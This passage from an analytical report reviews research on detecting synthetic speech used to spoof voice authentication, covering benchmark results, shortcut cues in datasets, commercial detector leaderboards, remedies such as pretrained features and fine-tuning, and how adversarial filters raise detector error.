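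In-the-Wild's fakes also predate most current voice-cloning software, so a low error on it is weak evidence about fakes made in 2026. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a more recent test, with 56.5 hours of audio from social media, deepfake detection platforms and other public submissions in 2024. Singh and colleagues report that the audio detectors' AUROC on it was about half its level on earlier benchmarks. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a detector that had scored close to 1 would have lost nearly all its ability to tell real from fake.

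### Does error rise with newer synthesisers?

In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) reanalysed an earlier evaluation by Kwok and colleagues, which paired more than 160 sets of spoofed speech with nine sets of genuine speech and calculated an EER for every pair. They used only its results for the strongest of three detectors. They grouped the spoofed sets by year of release and the genuine sets by type, such as audiobooks, meetings or interviews, and averaged the EERs within each group.

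Errors were low for spoofed sets from 2019 and 2021, still modest for 2022, and much higher for 2024 with nearly every type of genuine speech. All three detectors showed this increase, which was largest when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews and social media, and smallest when it came from people reading aloud. This matters for banks and call centres because their customers are having conversations rather than reading from a script.

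The cause is less certain than the rise itself. Berisha and colleagues attribute it mainly to newer synthesisers that no longer leave the traces older ones did, and they argue that training data can never cover every combination of conditions. But spoofed sets from different years also come from different research collections, with different speakers, languages of origin and processing, so comparing years partly means comparing collections. A set released in 2024 may also contain speech from older synthesisers. The analysis is good evidence that an unchanged detector gets worse on later collections, but weaker evidence that synthesis quality alone is responsible.

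In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs. A speaker verification model that accepts only 0.01% of ordinary impostors accepted the clones in 43% to 83% of attempts, depending on the program. A spoofing detector would therefore have to stop most of the clones.

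The detector the researchers trained for this purpose had an EER of 0.83% on new speakers cloned with the same three programs, but 24.84% on speech from eight other synthesis systems. The second test set had only 157 genuine and 169 synthetic clips. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19% to 32%, still far above 0.83%. A more serious weakness is that the researchers changed the source of the recordings along with the synthesisers. Most of the new clips came from closed systems or ones available only as demonstrations, whereas the training data came from a single speech collection. The detector may have reacted to differences in recording or processing unrelated to synthesis.

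Another result in the same study supports this doubt. Without retraining, the detector had EERs of 3.48% and 4.59% on the telephone and deepfake sets of ASVspoof 2021. Those sets are in English and contain attacks the detector wasn't trained on, so neither a new language nor an unseen attack was enough to produce an error near 25%. Hong and colleagues suspect diffusion models, which generate speech by gradually removing noise, and say that many of the failures involved them. That is plausible, but their test can't separate the effect of diffusion from that of the new recordings. Moderate background noise alone raised the EER from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training on artificially degraded speech brought it back to 2.55%.

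Singh and colleagues tested three synthesisers from 2024 and 2025 and found that the ranking of detectors depended on the synthesiser. One open detector had an EER of 7.1% on Dia2, which is designed for live dialogue, but 27.1% on MeloTTS, a small and fast program. Another had its lowest EER, 17.1%, on MeloTTS and its highest, 36.0%, on Maya1, which is built on a language model. At a stricter threshold, the share of genuine speech rejected can be much higher than the EER. When the first detector was set to let through only 1% of the MeloTTS fakes, it rejected 85% of genuine speech. Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, whose own detector did far better than the others in their comparison, so the results for its rivals deserve some caution.

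### New synthesiser or new genuine speech?

Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TWINSHIFT*, tried to separate the synthesiser from the speaker. They trained four detectors on fakes from one program, F5-TTS, and tested them on fakes from that program or from HierSpeech++, using either the same speakers or new ones. The average EERs were:

| | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar synthesiser | 1.0% | 5.2% |
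| New synthesiser | 39.6% | 54.8% |

In this experiment, the new synthesiser caused nearly all of the drop in the detectors' performance. But the experiment used the new speakers only for the fakes and kept the genuine recordings the same. It therefore didn't test the change that caused most of the errors in the 2021 deepfake challenge, where detectors mistook unfamiliar genuine speakers for fakes. All four detectors were also older designs without pre-trained networks, and the result comes from only one pair of synthesisers.

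The larger TWINSHIFT experiment also suggests that the choice of genuine speech matters. It uses six synthesisers, each paired with its own genuine recordings. Three of the pairs took their genuine speech from the same two collections, but from different speakers. Detectors trained on one of these three pairs had EERs between 0.05% and 17% on the other two, despite the new synthesiser and speakers. On the remaining three pairs, which used other genuine collections, their EERs ran from 22% to 84%. Familiar genuine speech may explain much of that gap, but the synthesisers differed too, since the first three used built-in voices and the others cloned voices from samples.

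*AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. Its 4,682 hours of fake speech were made by running every genuine recording through the same 21 synthesis systems, so the source of the genuine speech can change while the synthesisers stay fixed. Detectors trained on a single text-to-speech program had average EERs of 10% to 18% when the genuine speech came from the same source as in training, and 46% to 67% when it came from recordings of the US Congress. The fakes also changed, because they imitate the new speakers.

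Retraining one existing detector on 21 systems from AUDETER nearly eliminated its errors on those systems but barely changed its average error on outside sets. Its EER on AUDETER fell from 35.8% to 0.7%. On In-the-Wild, which shares neither speakers nor synthesis methods with AUDETER, its EER fell from 7.5% to 1.9%, but on DFADD, another outside set, it rose from 7.5% to 22.8%. The average over these two sets and a third outside set went from 13.2% to 13.1%. A closely related detector trained on a staged schedule did better, averaging 7.1% on the same three sets.

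### Commercial detectors in 2026

Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, has run a public comparison of detectors since May 2026. Its test set contains 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine and half from about 25 synthesis systems, including current commercial ones. Podonos keeps the labels secret and scores each detector at its default threshold, so the results reflect actual use better than an EER does.

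In the first release, Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, four open detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 were right on 48% to 63% of clips, where guessing would give 50%. In June, Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* added two trained on the newer ASVspoof 5 data, but these scored only 57% and 48%. Seven commercial detectors scored between 71% and 98%.

The open detectors did poorly for more than one reason. One labelled every clip as fake, perhaps only because its threshold was badly placed. Another, AASIST, was wrong about roughly half of the genuine clips and half of the fakes, which no simple adjustment will fix. Open detectors can do better, though. On DFBench, a leaderboard whose test set also has 4,524 files in the same six formats, the best open detector is right 90.6% of the time.

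Commercial detectors have since improved quickly. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the Podonos results up to the end of October. The lowest error rate fell from 1.95% in May to 0.07% in October, and the number of detectors above 95% accuracy grew from two to 13. One of the 13, Pella Research's pellav2, is an open model, with 95.8% accuracy. Two detectors from Neural Defend, which employs Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, shared first place with three errors each.

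These figures are strong evidence that a well-maintained detector can recognise current synthetic speech, but weaker evidence that it will do so on a real telephone call. All the genuine clips come from three widely used public collections, mostly of people reading aloud, and developers may well have trained on the same collections. The test is therefore a poor measure of how detectors handle unfamiliar genuine speech, which was the main difficulty in the 2021 deepfake challenge. Podonos has prepared telephone-compressed versions of the clips, but had published no results for them by the October release.

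The test clips have stayed the same since May, and companies can submit a new detector every month and see the score before deciding whether to publish it. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to this test. Resemble AI, which led the first three releases, also makes Chatterbox, one of the synthesisers in the test set.

Reality Defender's results differed widely between two tests. Its ASVspoof 5 entry had an EER of 5.5%, according to Selvarajan and colleagues, but its commercial detector, which may be a different model, flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips in the Podonos test as fake. A bank using the commercial detector at the threshold from that test would turn away more than half of its real customers.

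Results on ASVspoof 5 itself have improved as much as those on the Podonos test. The three commercial detectors that Dowerah and colleagues tested in 2025 had EERs of at least 9.9% on it. Selvarajan and colleagues now list commercial detectors on the same leaderboard at 0.38% to 0.79%, and their own at 0.14%. ASVspoof 5 had been public for a while by then, so these are scores on known attacks. But *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which the best commercial detector had an EER of 13.5% on newly generated fakes of the kind found online.

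### The study of 138 synthesis systems

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) provides the best evidence against a steady decline in detector accuracy. In an online game, 1,768 people judged whether clips were real or fake, and a machine detector judged the same clips. The fakes came from 138 synthesis systems, including commercial services and recent models. The detector was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the detector in a similar game in 2021, which used 13 attacks from ASVspoof 2019. Machine accuracy fell by one percentage point over a period in which synthetic speech improved greatly.

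Human listeners were more likely to mistake genuine speech for fake in 2026 than in 2021. Their accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while their accuracy on fakes was almost unchanged, going from 72.9% to 71.2%.

The two machine figures almost certainly belong to different detectors, because the 2026 detector feeds wav2vec 2.0 features into AASIST, a combination that Singh and colleagues trace to work published in 2022, after the first game. Müller and Choong trained it "on a mix of public and internal data". They do not say whether that mix included the 138 systems, but it could have, since most of the fakes came from two public collections, ASVspoof 5 and MLAAD. The genuine clips were also from public collections. Some overlap between training and test data is therefore likely, though unproven, so 94.5% is not a reliable measure of accuracy on unseen attacks.

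The study still matters because banks and telephone companies can also replace their detectors and train them on new fakes. It suggests that a developer who does so can keep average accuracy roughly level through five years of rapid progress in synthesis. It is not evidence that an unchanged detector from 2021 would have stayed accurate over those years, and the Podonos results for detectors trained on 2019 data suggest that many would not have. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also supports updating detectors. It reports overtaking the public systems on the Speech DF Arena leaderboard chiefly through broader training data, balanced sampling and more varied audio processing, with no elaborate new design.

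Even the updated detector's accuracy varied by type of synthesis system. Müller and Choong found that it exceeded 99% on four of ten families, but reached only 84.7% on diffusion models and 83.7% on systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text. The detector missed about one in six fakes from this last family, which dominates open-source speech synthesis.

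## Why do spoofing detectors miss new attacks, and what helps?

A spoofing detector learns whatever cues distinguish genuine from fake recordings in its training data. Some of these cues are accidents of how researchers assembled the dataset. Others are real traces of speech synthesis, but only of the programs that supplied the training examples. A detector that relies on either kind of cue fails when a new attack lacks it or when genuine speech starts to carry it.

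### Accidental cues in the recordings

In the 2017 replay challenge, some genuine recordings contained stretches of digital silence, in which every sample is exactly zero. Playing such a recording through a loudspeaker and re-recording it adds a little noise, which turns the zeros into small non-zero values. A detector could therefore recognise these recordings as genuine without analysing any speech. *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing* (Chettri, Mishra and colleagues, 2018) reports that the silent frames at the start of genuine files strongly influenced its models' predictions.

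The organisers corrected the zeros in a second version of the data, released in February 2018. Delgado, Todisco and colleagues explain in *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0* that the anomaly affected few recordings but may still have influenced results. The correction was incomplete, since *Speech endpoint annotations and artefact details for ASVspoof 2017 version 2.0 dataset* (2020) lists artefacts in the new version. In *Voice biometric system security design and analysis of countermeasures for replay attacks*, Chettri studied a neural network about as accurate as the 2017 winner and found that it relied heavily on the first few milliseconds of each recording. By then researchers had published more than 60 papers using the dataset, but according to *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems* (2020), none of them had tried to find out why the detectors seemed to work.

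In the 2019 synthetic speech data, the accidental cue was the length of the silence. Developers of text-to-speech software usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the software starts speaking at once, whereas genuine recordings tend to begin and end with a pause. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) gave a small neural network only the duration of the silence at the start of each recording, and it reached an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation set. RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, had an EER of 3.6% when trained on the original recordings and 15.5% when trained on trimmed ones.

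Silence can also be a legitimate cue, because real silence contains faint background noise that a synthesiser may imitate badly. Trimming the silence removes this noise too, so the increase may overstate how much RawNet2 depended on length alone. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) found a similar problem in that year's simulated replay data, where the informative silence was mostly at the end of the recording.

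Detectors built on large pre-trained networks can learn the same shortcut. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) added four seconds of silence to fake recordings and measured the detection cost without changing the threshold. Silence before the speech raised the cost from 0.004 to about 0.26 for a detector trained on 2019 data. The cost still rose from 0.006 to about 0.10 when ASVspoof 5 recordings were added to the training data. They conclude that more data does not remove a shortcut if the new data contains it too, as the ASVspoof 5 training set does.

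That conclusion is probably too strong. The detector analyses only about four seconds of audio, so silence at the front may push nearly all of the speech out of its input. Silence after the speech is a fairer test, and it raised the cost to about 0.18 for the first detector but only about 0.03 for the second. The extra data seems to have removed much, but not all, of the dependence on silence.

### Traces of particular synthesis methods

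Even with perfectly matched silence, a detector can learn to recognise the programs that produced its training data instead of synthetic speech in general. That probably explains why detectors had trouble with unit selection in 2015 and 2024, and with genuine speech that had passed through a neural codec.

A newer attack called FOICE guesses a person's voice from a photograph of their face, so the attacker needs no recording of the victim. Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues tested four existing detectors on it in *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025). One, designed to find vocoder traces, missed 605 of 687 fakes and flagged a quarter of the genuine clips. AASIST, which works directly on the waveform, caught every fake but flagged a third of the genuine clips.

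FOICE uses a vocoder to produce its final audio, and the first detector may have missed it because that detector had learned the traces of other vocoders and did not recognise this one. This explanation is simpler than Nguyen and colleagues' argument that FOICE lacks the traces such detectors look for because it starts from a face.

### Do conditions multiply faster than data?

Berisha and colleagues argue that developers can never collect enough data to close these gaps. The amount they need is a product:

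recordings needed = n × devices × environments × codecs × languages × … × attack families

Suppose a detector has to handle 5 devices, 5 codecs and 10 attack families. That makes 250 combinations, each of which needs its own recordings. One new attack family adds 25 combinations, because it can arrive through any pairing of device and codec, and one new codec adds 50. If the detector must also work in four languages, the 250 combinations become 1,000. Data collection only adds recordings one batch at a time. Berisha and colleagues call the growing shortfall "coverage debt" and point out that an attacker needs only one uncovered combination.

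The arithmetic is right, but it matters only if a detector has to learn each combination separately. Suppose the device, the codec and the attack family each shifted the detector's score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other two. The detector would then need examples of each device, codec and attack family, 20 in total, but not of all 250 combinations. A new attack family would require one batch of recordings instead of 25.

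Berisha and colleagues reject this possibility. They argue that speech recognition generalises because human speech has a stable structure, while deepfake detection depends on small residual differences that change from one condition to the next. But their experiment doesn't test this claim, because they ran already trained detectors on many datasets without varying the training data.

In *Generalization of Spoofing Countermeasures*, Paul, Sahidullah and Saha (2019) left one type of attack out of the training set at a time. In a dataset where every attack came through a loudspeaker, leaving out replayed natural speech raised the average equal error rate (EER) on that type from 1.3% to 23.9%. Leaving out synthetic speech or voice conversion raised the EER on the missing type only from zero to about 0.1%. In the ASVspoof 2015 data, one version of their detector did almost as well on synthetic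 speech without training on it (7.3%, against 6.4% with full training), but leaving out voice conversion raised the EER on that type from 0.5% to 12.8%.

These attacks are old and the detectors are simple, but the results show that learning carries over between some cells, sometimes in only one direction. The strict form of the coverage argument is therefore wrong. A developer can also fill a whole layer of cells with one program that runs every existing recording through a new codec. Simulation works less well for rooms and loudspeakers, as the failure of training on simulated replays showed in 2019 and 2021. The point about attackers still holds, because they can look for the cells that the learning did not reach.

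Berisha and colleagues also argue that detectors will make some errors no matter how much data they are trained on. As synthetic speech improves, its acoustic properties overlap more with those of real speech under ordinary noise and compression, so every detector will have some minimum error rate. They don't estimate that minimum, though the difference between 0.1% and 20% would matter greatly to a bank. Estimating it requires separating attacks that are hard to detect from attacks that are merely unfamiliar to the detector.

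### Harder attacks or merely different ones

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, proposed a way to make this separation. Let E(A→B) be the EER of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. The increase in error when a detector trained on A moves to B is then the sum of two parts:

E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

The first bracket measures hardness, which is how much worse the detector does on the new data even after training on it. The second measures difference, which is the extra error from training on the old data instead.

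They trained four detectors, using ASVspoof 2019 as the old dataset and trimming silence from all recordings. To check that the method could detect hardness, they also cut the 2019 recordings to a quarter of a second. The table gives the results in percentage points of EER for RawNet2 and for a detector built on the pre-trained network wav2vec 2.0.

| New data | RawNet2: hardness | RawNet2: difference | wav2vec 2.0: hardness | wav2vec 2.0: difference |
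|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 recordings cut to 0.25 s | 30.4 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | −0.6 | 15.9 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | −2.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| In-the-Wild | −6.4 | 47.0 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

Shortening the recordings made the task harder, but on the three new datasets, almost all of the extra error came from their differences from the old dataset. A negative figure means the new dataset was easier than the old one for a detector trained on it.

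The distinction matters for forecasting because retraining fixes only the errors that occur because an attack differs from the training data. If new attacks are merely different, the error rate jumps when one appears and falls again after developers retrain on examples of it, so security depends on how quickly they get those examples. If attacks are also becoming harder to detect, the error rate after each round of retraining will be higher than after the last.

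The method probably understates hardness. Müller and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test portion contained the same attacks as the training portion, along with any remaining shortcuts. A low E(B→B) therefore means that a detector can separate the two classes in that dataset, but it may do so without detecting traces of synthesis. "Difference" also includes the effect of unfamiliar genuine speech, which was the main problem in the 2021 deepfake task.

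The datasets are also too old to show whether current attacks are harder to detect. Müller and Choong's 2026 detector missed many fakes from synthesisers that work like language models, even though it may have trained on some of them. That suggests some recent attacks are harder as well as different.

### How much the remedies help

Large pre-trained speech networks have brought the biggest measured gains. Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, cite earlier work in which a simple classifier using such a network's output cut the EER over eight datasets from 30.9% to 8.8%. Their own detector, trained only on 2019 data, had an average EER of 8.4% on six other datasets when it took its input from the seventh of the network's 24 layers, but 23.4% when it used the fourth. On the 2019 data the two versions were almost equal, at 0.8% and 1.0%, so a developer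 testing only on familiar data could easily have chosen the worse one.

Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, combined four layers and reached an EER of 4.9% on In-the-Wild, compared with 34.8% for AASIST. They ranked the layers partly by their accuracy on In-the-Wild, so the result is not a clean test on unseen data, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. The detector had trained only on 2019 data, so pre-trained features can apparently remove much of the error that Müller and colleagues attributed to differences between attacks, even without examples of the new attacks.

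Augmentation (randomly altering the training recordings) works well against the conditions it imitates, such as the background noise in the 2026 study of cloned Mandarin voices. But Beheshti and colleagues point out that adding noise, echo or compression does not add new synthesis methods to the training data.

Removing a shortcut can also make a detector perform worse. Rubio and colleagues trained a detector on recordings heavily altered with silence trimming, noise, echo and simulated codecs. Adding silence then raised its detection cost by less than half, but its detection cost on unaltered 2019 recordings was 0.203, about fifty times that of a lightly augmented version. It also did worse on the 2021 telephone data, at 0.44 against 0.30. Removing a shortcut does little for a bank if the detector has no equally good cue to replace it.

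Mixing training sets can help, but adding more data can also make a detector worse. When Wang and colleagues pooled their 14 test collections and applied a single threshold, the best single training set gave an EER of 15.2%. Combining the ASVspoof 5 and 2015 sets lowered this to 12.7%, but adding the 2019 set raised it to about 14%. Detectors can also learn new shortcuts from the extra data. In Rubio and colleagues' tests, loud background noise raised the cost of the detector trained only on 2019 data from 0.004 to about 0.02. For the detector trained on both 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, the cost rose much more, from 0.006 to about 0.30. Wang and colleagues also cite later work in which detectors trained on a carefully reduced dataset did at least as well as those trained on all of it.

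Another common remedy is fusion, which combines the scores of several detectors. Wang and colleagues describe ten leading stand-alone detection entries, all of which used fusion, with between two and ten detectors each. The gain can be small. In Chettri and colleagues' comparison of the 2017 entries, the winning combination of three systems had an EER of 6.73%, compared with 7.34% for the best of the three alone.

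Fusion helps most when the detectors make different mistakes, which is one reason to share Wang and colleagues' concern that designs have become too similar. The five best open entries all relied on one of two pre-trained networks, and many closed entries combined the same kind of spectrogram with the same family of neural network. Wang and colleagues suspect that progress in architecture is reaching a bottleneck, and that gains now depend more on data, augmentation and fusion. Similar detectors may also share weaknesses, so that an attack that gets past one gets past many. This risk is plausible but not well established, since the ranking of the top three closed entries still changed from attack to attack.

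Once developers have examples of a new attack, they can fine-tune an existing detector on them. Nguyen and colleagues did this with about 4,200 FOICE fakes and a larger number of genuine clips. The EERs of three of the four detectors fell from 16.3%, 27.1% and 56.6% to below 0.5%, and the fourth's fell from 43.3% to 15.0%. So for the first three, FOICE fakes had been unfamiliar but not especially hard to detect.

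The fine-tuning made some of the detectors worse at other attacks. On speech from SpeechT5, a generator left out of the fine-tuning, the accuracy of the detector designed to find vocoder traces fell from 38.7% to 3.9%, and another lost nearly 10%. The fine-tuning data contained no older fakes and more genuine speech than fake, so the detectors may just have become more likely to label any recording genuine. Accuracy at a single threshold can't distinguish that from real forgetting. AASIST's accuracy on SpeechT5 stayed about the same. Only one detector improved on both generators, and it was designed to separate features common to many kinds of fake from those specific to one method.

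## How quickly do voice attackers and defenders adapt?

Attackers can get past a spoofing detector without knowing that it exists, by using newer speech synthesis software. Companies and researchers improve synthesis for audiobooks, assistants and dubbing, and the new voices often lack the traces that older detectors rely on. Deliberate evasion is a separate process, in which an attacker studies a detector and alters fake speech until it passes. The two processes need separate timelines because most synthesis researchers ignore detectors, while a determined attacker can respond to each fix to the detector.

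The ASVspoof challenges mostly measured the effects of general progress in synthesis, so they are limited evidence about determined attackers. Wang and colleagues note that before the 2024 edition, the organisers checked only that attacks fooled a speaker verification system, not that they got past a spoofing detector. Even in 2024, only four of the 32 attacks in the dataset used processing optimised directly against a detector.

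### From publication to detection

The table shows when each of seven synthesis methods was published, when it first appeared in an ASVspoof test, and when a detector first achieved an EER below 5% against it, an arbitrary but reasonable mark of success. Most publication dates are those of the papers that Wang and colleagues cite. Preprints and software often came out earlier, so the true lags may be longer.

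| Method | Published | First ASVspoof test | First EER below 5% | Lag from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaryTTS voice-building toolkit (unit selection) | 2011 | 2015 | 2016, after the contest | About 5 years |
| WaveNet | September 2016 | 2019 | April 2019 | About 2.5 years |
| Tacotron 2 | 2018 | 2019 | April 2019 | About 1 year |
| YourTTS, as released ready-trained | 2022 | 2024 | Unclear; typical strong entries were above 11% in 2024 | At least 2 years for most detectors |
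| XTTS | 2024 | 2024 | 2024, on uncompressed speech | Under 1 year |
| FOICE (voice from a photograph) | 2024 | None | 2025, after retraining | About 1 year |
| Speech made with neural codecs | 2023 (Encodec) | None as an attack | None in the ASVspoof 5 follow-up tests | Still open |

Many people expected WaveNet, which generates a waveform one sample at a time, to defeat detectors. The organisers included it in the 2019 data, along with Tacotron 2. In *ASVspoof 2019*, the paper describing those data, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) warned that spoofing was "very much a moving target". But the winning entry already did well against these attacks in the first results, which Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) published that April in a separate paper also titled *ASVspoof 2019*. With an EER of 0.22%, it accepted at most about 3% of the fakes from any one of the thirteen attacks, if each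 attack contributed the same number of recordings.

Much of the lag for WaveNet comes from the test schedule. WaveNet appeared a few months before the 2017 edition, but that edition tested only replayed speech, so WaveNet wasn't tested until the next one. Editions have been two years apart, except for the latest, which came after three. A typical neural method has therefore reached a public test about one edition late, so the lag in the table measures the time until that test rather than the time a good developer needed to adapt.

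Among the recent methods, codec-based speech is the one defenders have been slowest to cover. ASVspoof 5 used Encodec to compress recordings, but none of its 32 attacks used a neural codec to generate the voice. When Wang and colleagues later tested a detector on the codec fakes in Codecfake, the best of their seven training choices gave an EER of 21.7%. A detector trained on codec fakes might do much better, so this result reflects a gap in the training data more than a limit on what detectors can do.

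Building a challenge dataset is slow. Wang and colleagues describe the ASVspoof 5 data as 2.5 years of work by 18 teams on three continents. Its eight training attacks came from four synthesis methods, all published in 2020 or 2021, so the methods were three to four years old when contestants used the data. The organisers released the database on 18 December 2024. A developer who trains a detector on that set alone in late 2026 is using examples from methods at least five years old.

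### Why publication dates predict so little

Detectors trained on old data still worked well against some attacks. AASIST, one of the baseline detectors in ASVspoof 5, had an equal error rate of 1.2% on uncompressed speech from XTTS, a voice-cloning model published in the year of the contest, but 23.2% on YourTTS, which was two years older.

A second comparison from the same data suggests why. Contributors had also trained their own version of YourTTS for the development set, and on that version AASIST had an EER of 1.2%. The contributors' version imitated its victims poorly, fooling the speaker verification system no more often than an ordinary impostor would. The ready-trained version raised the verification system's EER from 2.2% to 26.7%. The two versions also used different components to represent the speaker's voice, so training data may not be the whole explanation. But a bank can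 evidently learn very little about the threat from a published design until somebody releases a well-trained copy. The release date of that copy matters more to an attacker than the date of the paper, but the challenge papers don't record such dates consistently, and nobody seems to have collected them.

Detectors can also lose the ability to catch an old attack. Researchers had learned to detect MaryTTS voices by 2016, and the 2019 edition of ASVspoof included one in its training data. The ASVspoof 5 training set had no unit-selection speech, and AASIST's EER on the MaryTTS attack was 62.6% even without compression. An EER above 50% means the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. Contestants had some warning, because a simpler unit-selection attack in the development set gave an EER of 78.9%. But the rules of the closed condition let them use that set only to check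 their detectors, not to train them.

FOICE provides the best evidence on how quickly developers can repair a detector once they have examples of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues needed only 5 to 30 passes through the training data to retrain each of their detectors. They don't report how long this took, but retraining on a few thousand clips is a small job by current standards. Most of the year between the attack paper and the repair must have gone to other things, such as deciding to test FOICE. They also had the advantage of working with a published attack. A bank facing a private tool would first have to notice the attack and then obtain enough recordings of it.

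### What tuning did to detection error

Contributors to ASVspoof 5 could tune their synthesisers against the stand-in detectors by submitting up to 500 fake recordings per round to an online platform and seeing the resulting error rates. Wang and colleagues report that three of the five contributors raised these error rates, but that use of the platform was "modest", probably because of the cost. It is also not obvious how to change a speech synthesiser to make a detector fail.

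We can follow the progress of three attacks. For two of them, the contributors kept the version that best fooled speaker verification. Only A11's contributors chose their version by its effect on the detectors. Even so, the detector AASIST had an equal error rate (EER) of only 4.8% on A11, its second-lowest on the eight development attacks. The EER might have been even lower without this tuning, but choosing among versions of an ordinary synthesiser did not produce a dangerous attack.

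The seven "adversarial" attacks were much more deliberate, because their makers passed finished fakes through filters optimised against particular systems. The table gives AASIST's EER before and after filtering, for uncompressed speech only, because compression alone raises the error.

| Original fake speech | Target of the tuning | EER before | EER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17, text-to-speech | Detector | 8.3% | 52.2% |
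| A17, text-to-speech | Detector and speaker verification | 8.3% | 43.8% |
| A09, text-to-speech | Detector | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| A12, unit selection | Detector | 78.9% | 30.7% |
| A22, text-to-speech | Speaker verification | 8.1% | 24.1% |
| A25, voice conversion | Speaker verification | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| A26, voice conversion | Speaker verification | 20.0% | 22.9% |

The tuning against AASIST made the detector useless on A17 and quadrupled its error on A09. A12 is the exception. AASIST already rated that attack as more genuine than real speech, but it did this much less often after the filtering, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. The comparisons for A09 and A12 are slightly less clean than the others because the untuned versions come from the development set, which has different speakers.

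They conclude that filters aimed only at speaker verification generally failed to raise detection error. That is true of their overall figures, where two of the three errors fell. On uncompressed speech, however, all three rose by between 3 and 16 percentage points, so compression seems to hide the effect. Even among adversarial attacks, then, some of the damage to the detector was a by-product of tuning the attack to fool speaker verification.

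The attacks also worked on a detector that their makers had not targeted. The EER of RawNet2, the other baseline, rose from 14.5% on A17 to 53.2% on the version tuned against AASIST. AASIST uses part of RawNet2's design, so this transfer is less surprising than it would be between unrelated detectors.

Speech tuned to fool the detector was a worse imitation of the victim, which lowered the speaker verification system's EER from 37.4% on A17 to 22.0% on the tuned version. Adding the filter aimed at speaker verification brought it back up to 33.4%. The tuned speech also scored lower on software that estimates audio quality. Using only those scores to tell fake from genuine speech gave an EER of 23.0% for A17 but 1.5% after tuning against the detector. Wang and colleagues suggest combining such scores with ordinary detection. This might stop the present attacks, though compression lowers the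 quality of genuine calls too, and an attacker who knew about the check could include quality in the tuning.

### Did pretrained models close the gap?

Large pretrained speech networks appeared to remove most of the added danger of adversarial attacks. The best EER over all attacks in ASVspoof 5 was 2.6% in the open condition, compared with 8.6% in the closed condition. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks narrowed greatly but did not close. In the combined task with speaker verification, the tuned version of A17 that had defeated AASIST became the easiest of the seven to detect.

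But its makers had tuned it against AASIST, so the pretrained detectors never faced an attack designed for them. Alavi (2026) tested such an attack in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*. For each trained detector, Alavi optimised one filter with full knowledge of the detector's internals and applied it to every fake recording. The EER of the standard detector, which combined a large pretrained network with AASIST, rose from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019 data and from 11.0% to 37.2% on In-the-Wild.

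Alavi then tried several ways of training a more robust detector. The table gives the average EERs over five training runs.

| Training method | In-the-Wild, no attack | In-the-Wild, tuned attack | ASVspoof 2019, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0% | 37.2% | 14.0% |
| Random filters added | 13.2% | 36.7% | 8.7% |
| Worst-case filters added | 13.1% | 27.8% | 5.1% |
| Worst-case noise added | 11.5% | 44.9% | 6.4% |

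Training on random filters, the usual way to prepare a detector for varied recording conditions, gave almost no protection on the In-the-Wild dataset. Training on noise designed to mislead the detector, a common defence, made it perform worse there than with no defence at all. Only training on filters continually updated to fool the detector helped on both datasets, but it also increased errors on ordinary recordings.

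The evidence for this partial success is fairly good but mixed. Alavi fixed the hypotheses and tests of two studies in advance. In the first, worst-case filters did no better than random ones. The second used smaller filters and ten training runs, and there worst-case filters lowered the EER under attack on In-the-Wild from 36.7% to 28.7%. The 5.1% in the table is optimistic because Alavi chose the filter sizes after seeing results on that dataset; fresh runs gave 7.4%.

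A change that took less computation helped about as much. Developers usually save several versions of a detector during training and keep the one with the fewest errors on familiar attacks. Alavi instead chose the version that did best on unfamiliar synthesis systems, with and without a brief trial attack. On a held-out part of the ASVspoof 5 data, the standard detector's EER under attack was 18.3% with this rule, compared with 47.4% with the usual one. Worst-case training gave 19.5% with the new rule, but twice the error on unaltered speech. The comparison rests on three training runs, and the better standard detector came from a longer run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

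These results are for an attacker who can inspect the detector, which few fraudsters can do with a bank's, and Alavi set no limit on how bad the filtered speech could sound. They still show that defenders have been slower to counter this type of filter attack than they were to catch up with WaveNet. Researchers published it in 2023 and ASVspoof 5 included it in 2024, but in November 2026 the best In-the-Wild result under attack was still an EER of about 28%.

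### Evidence from voice authentication in use

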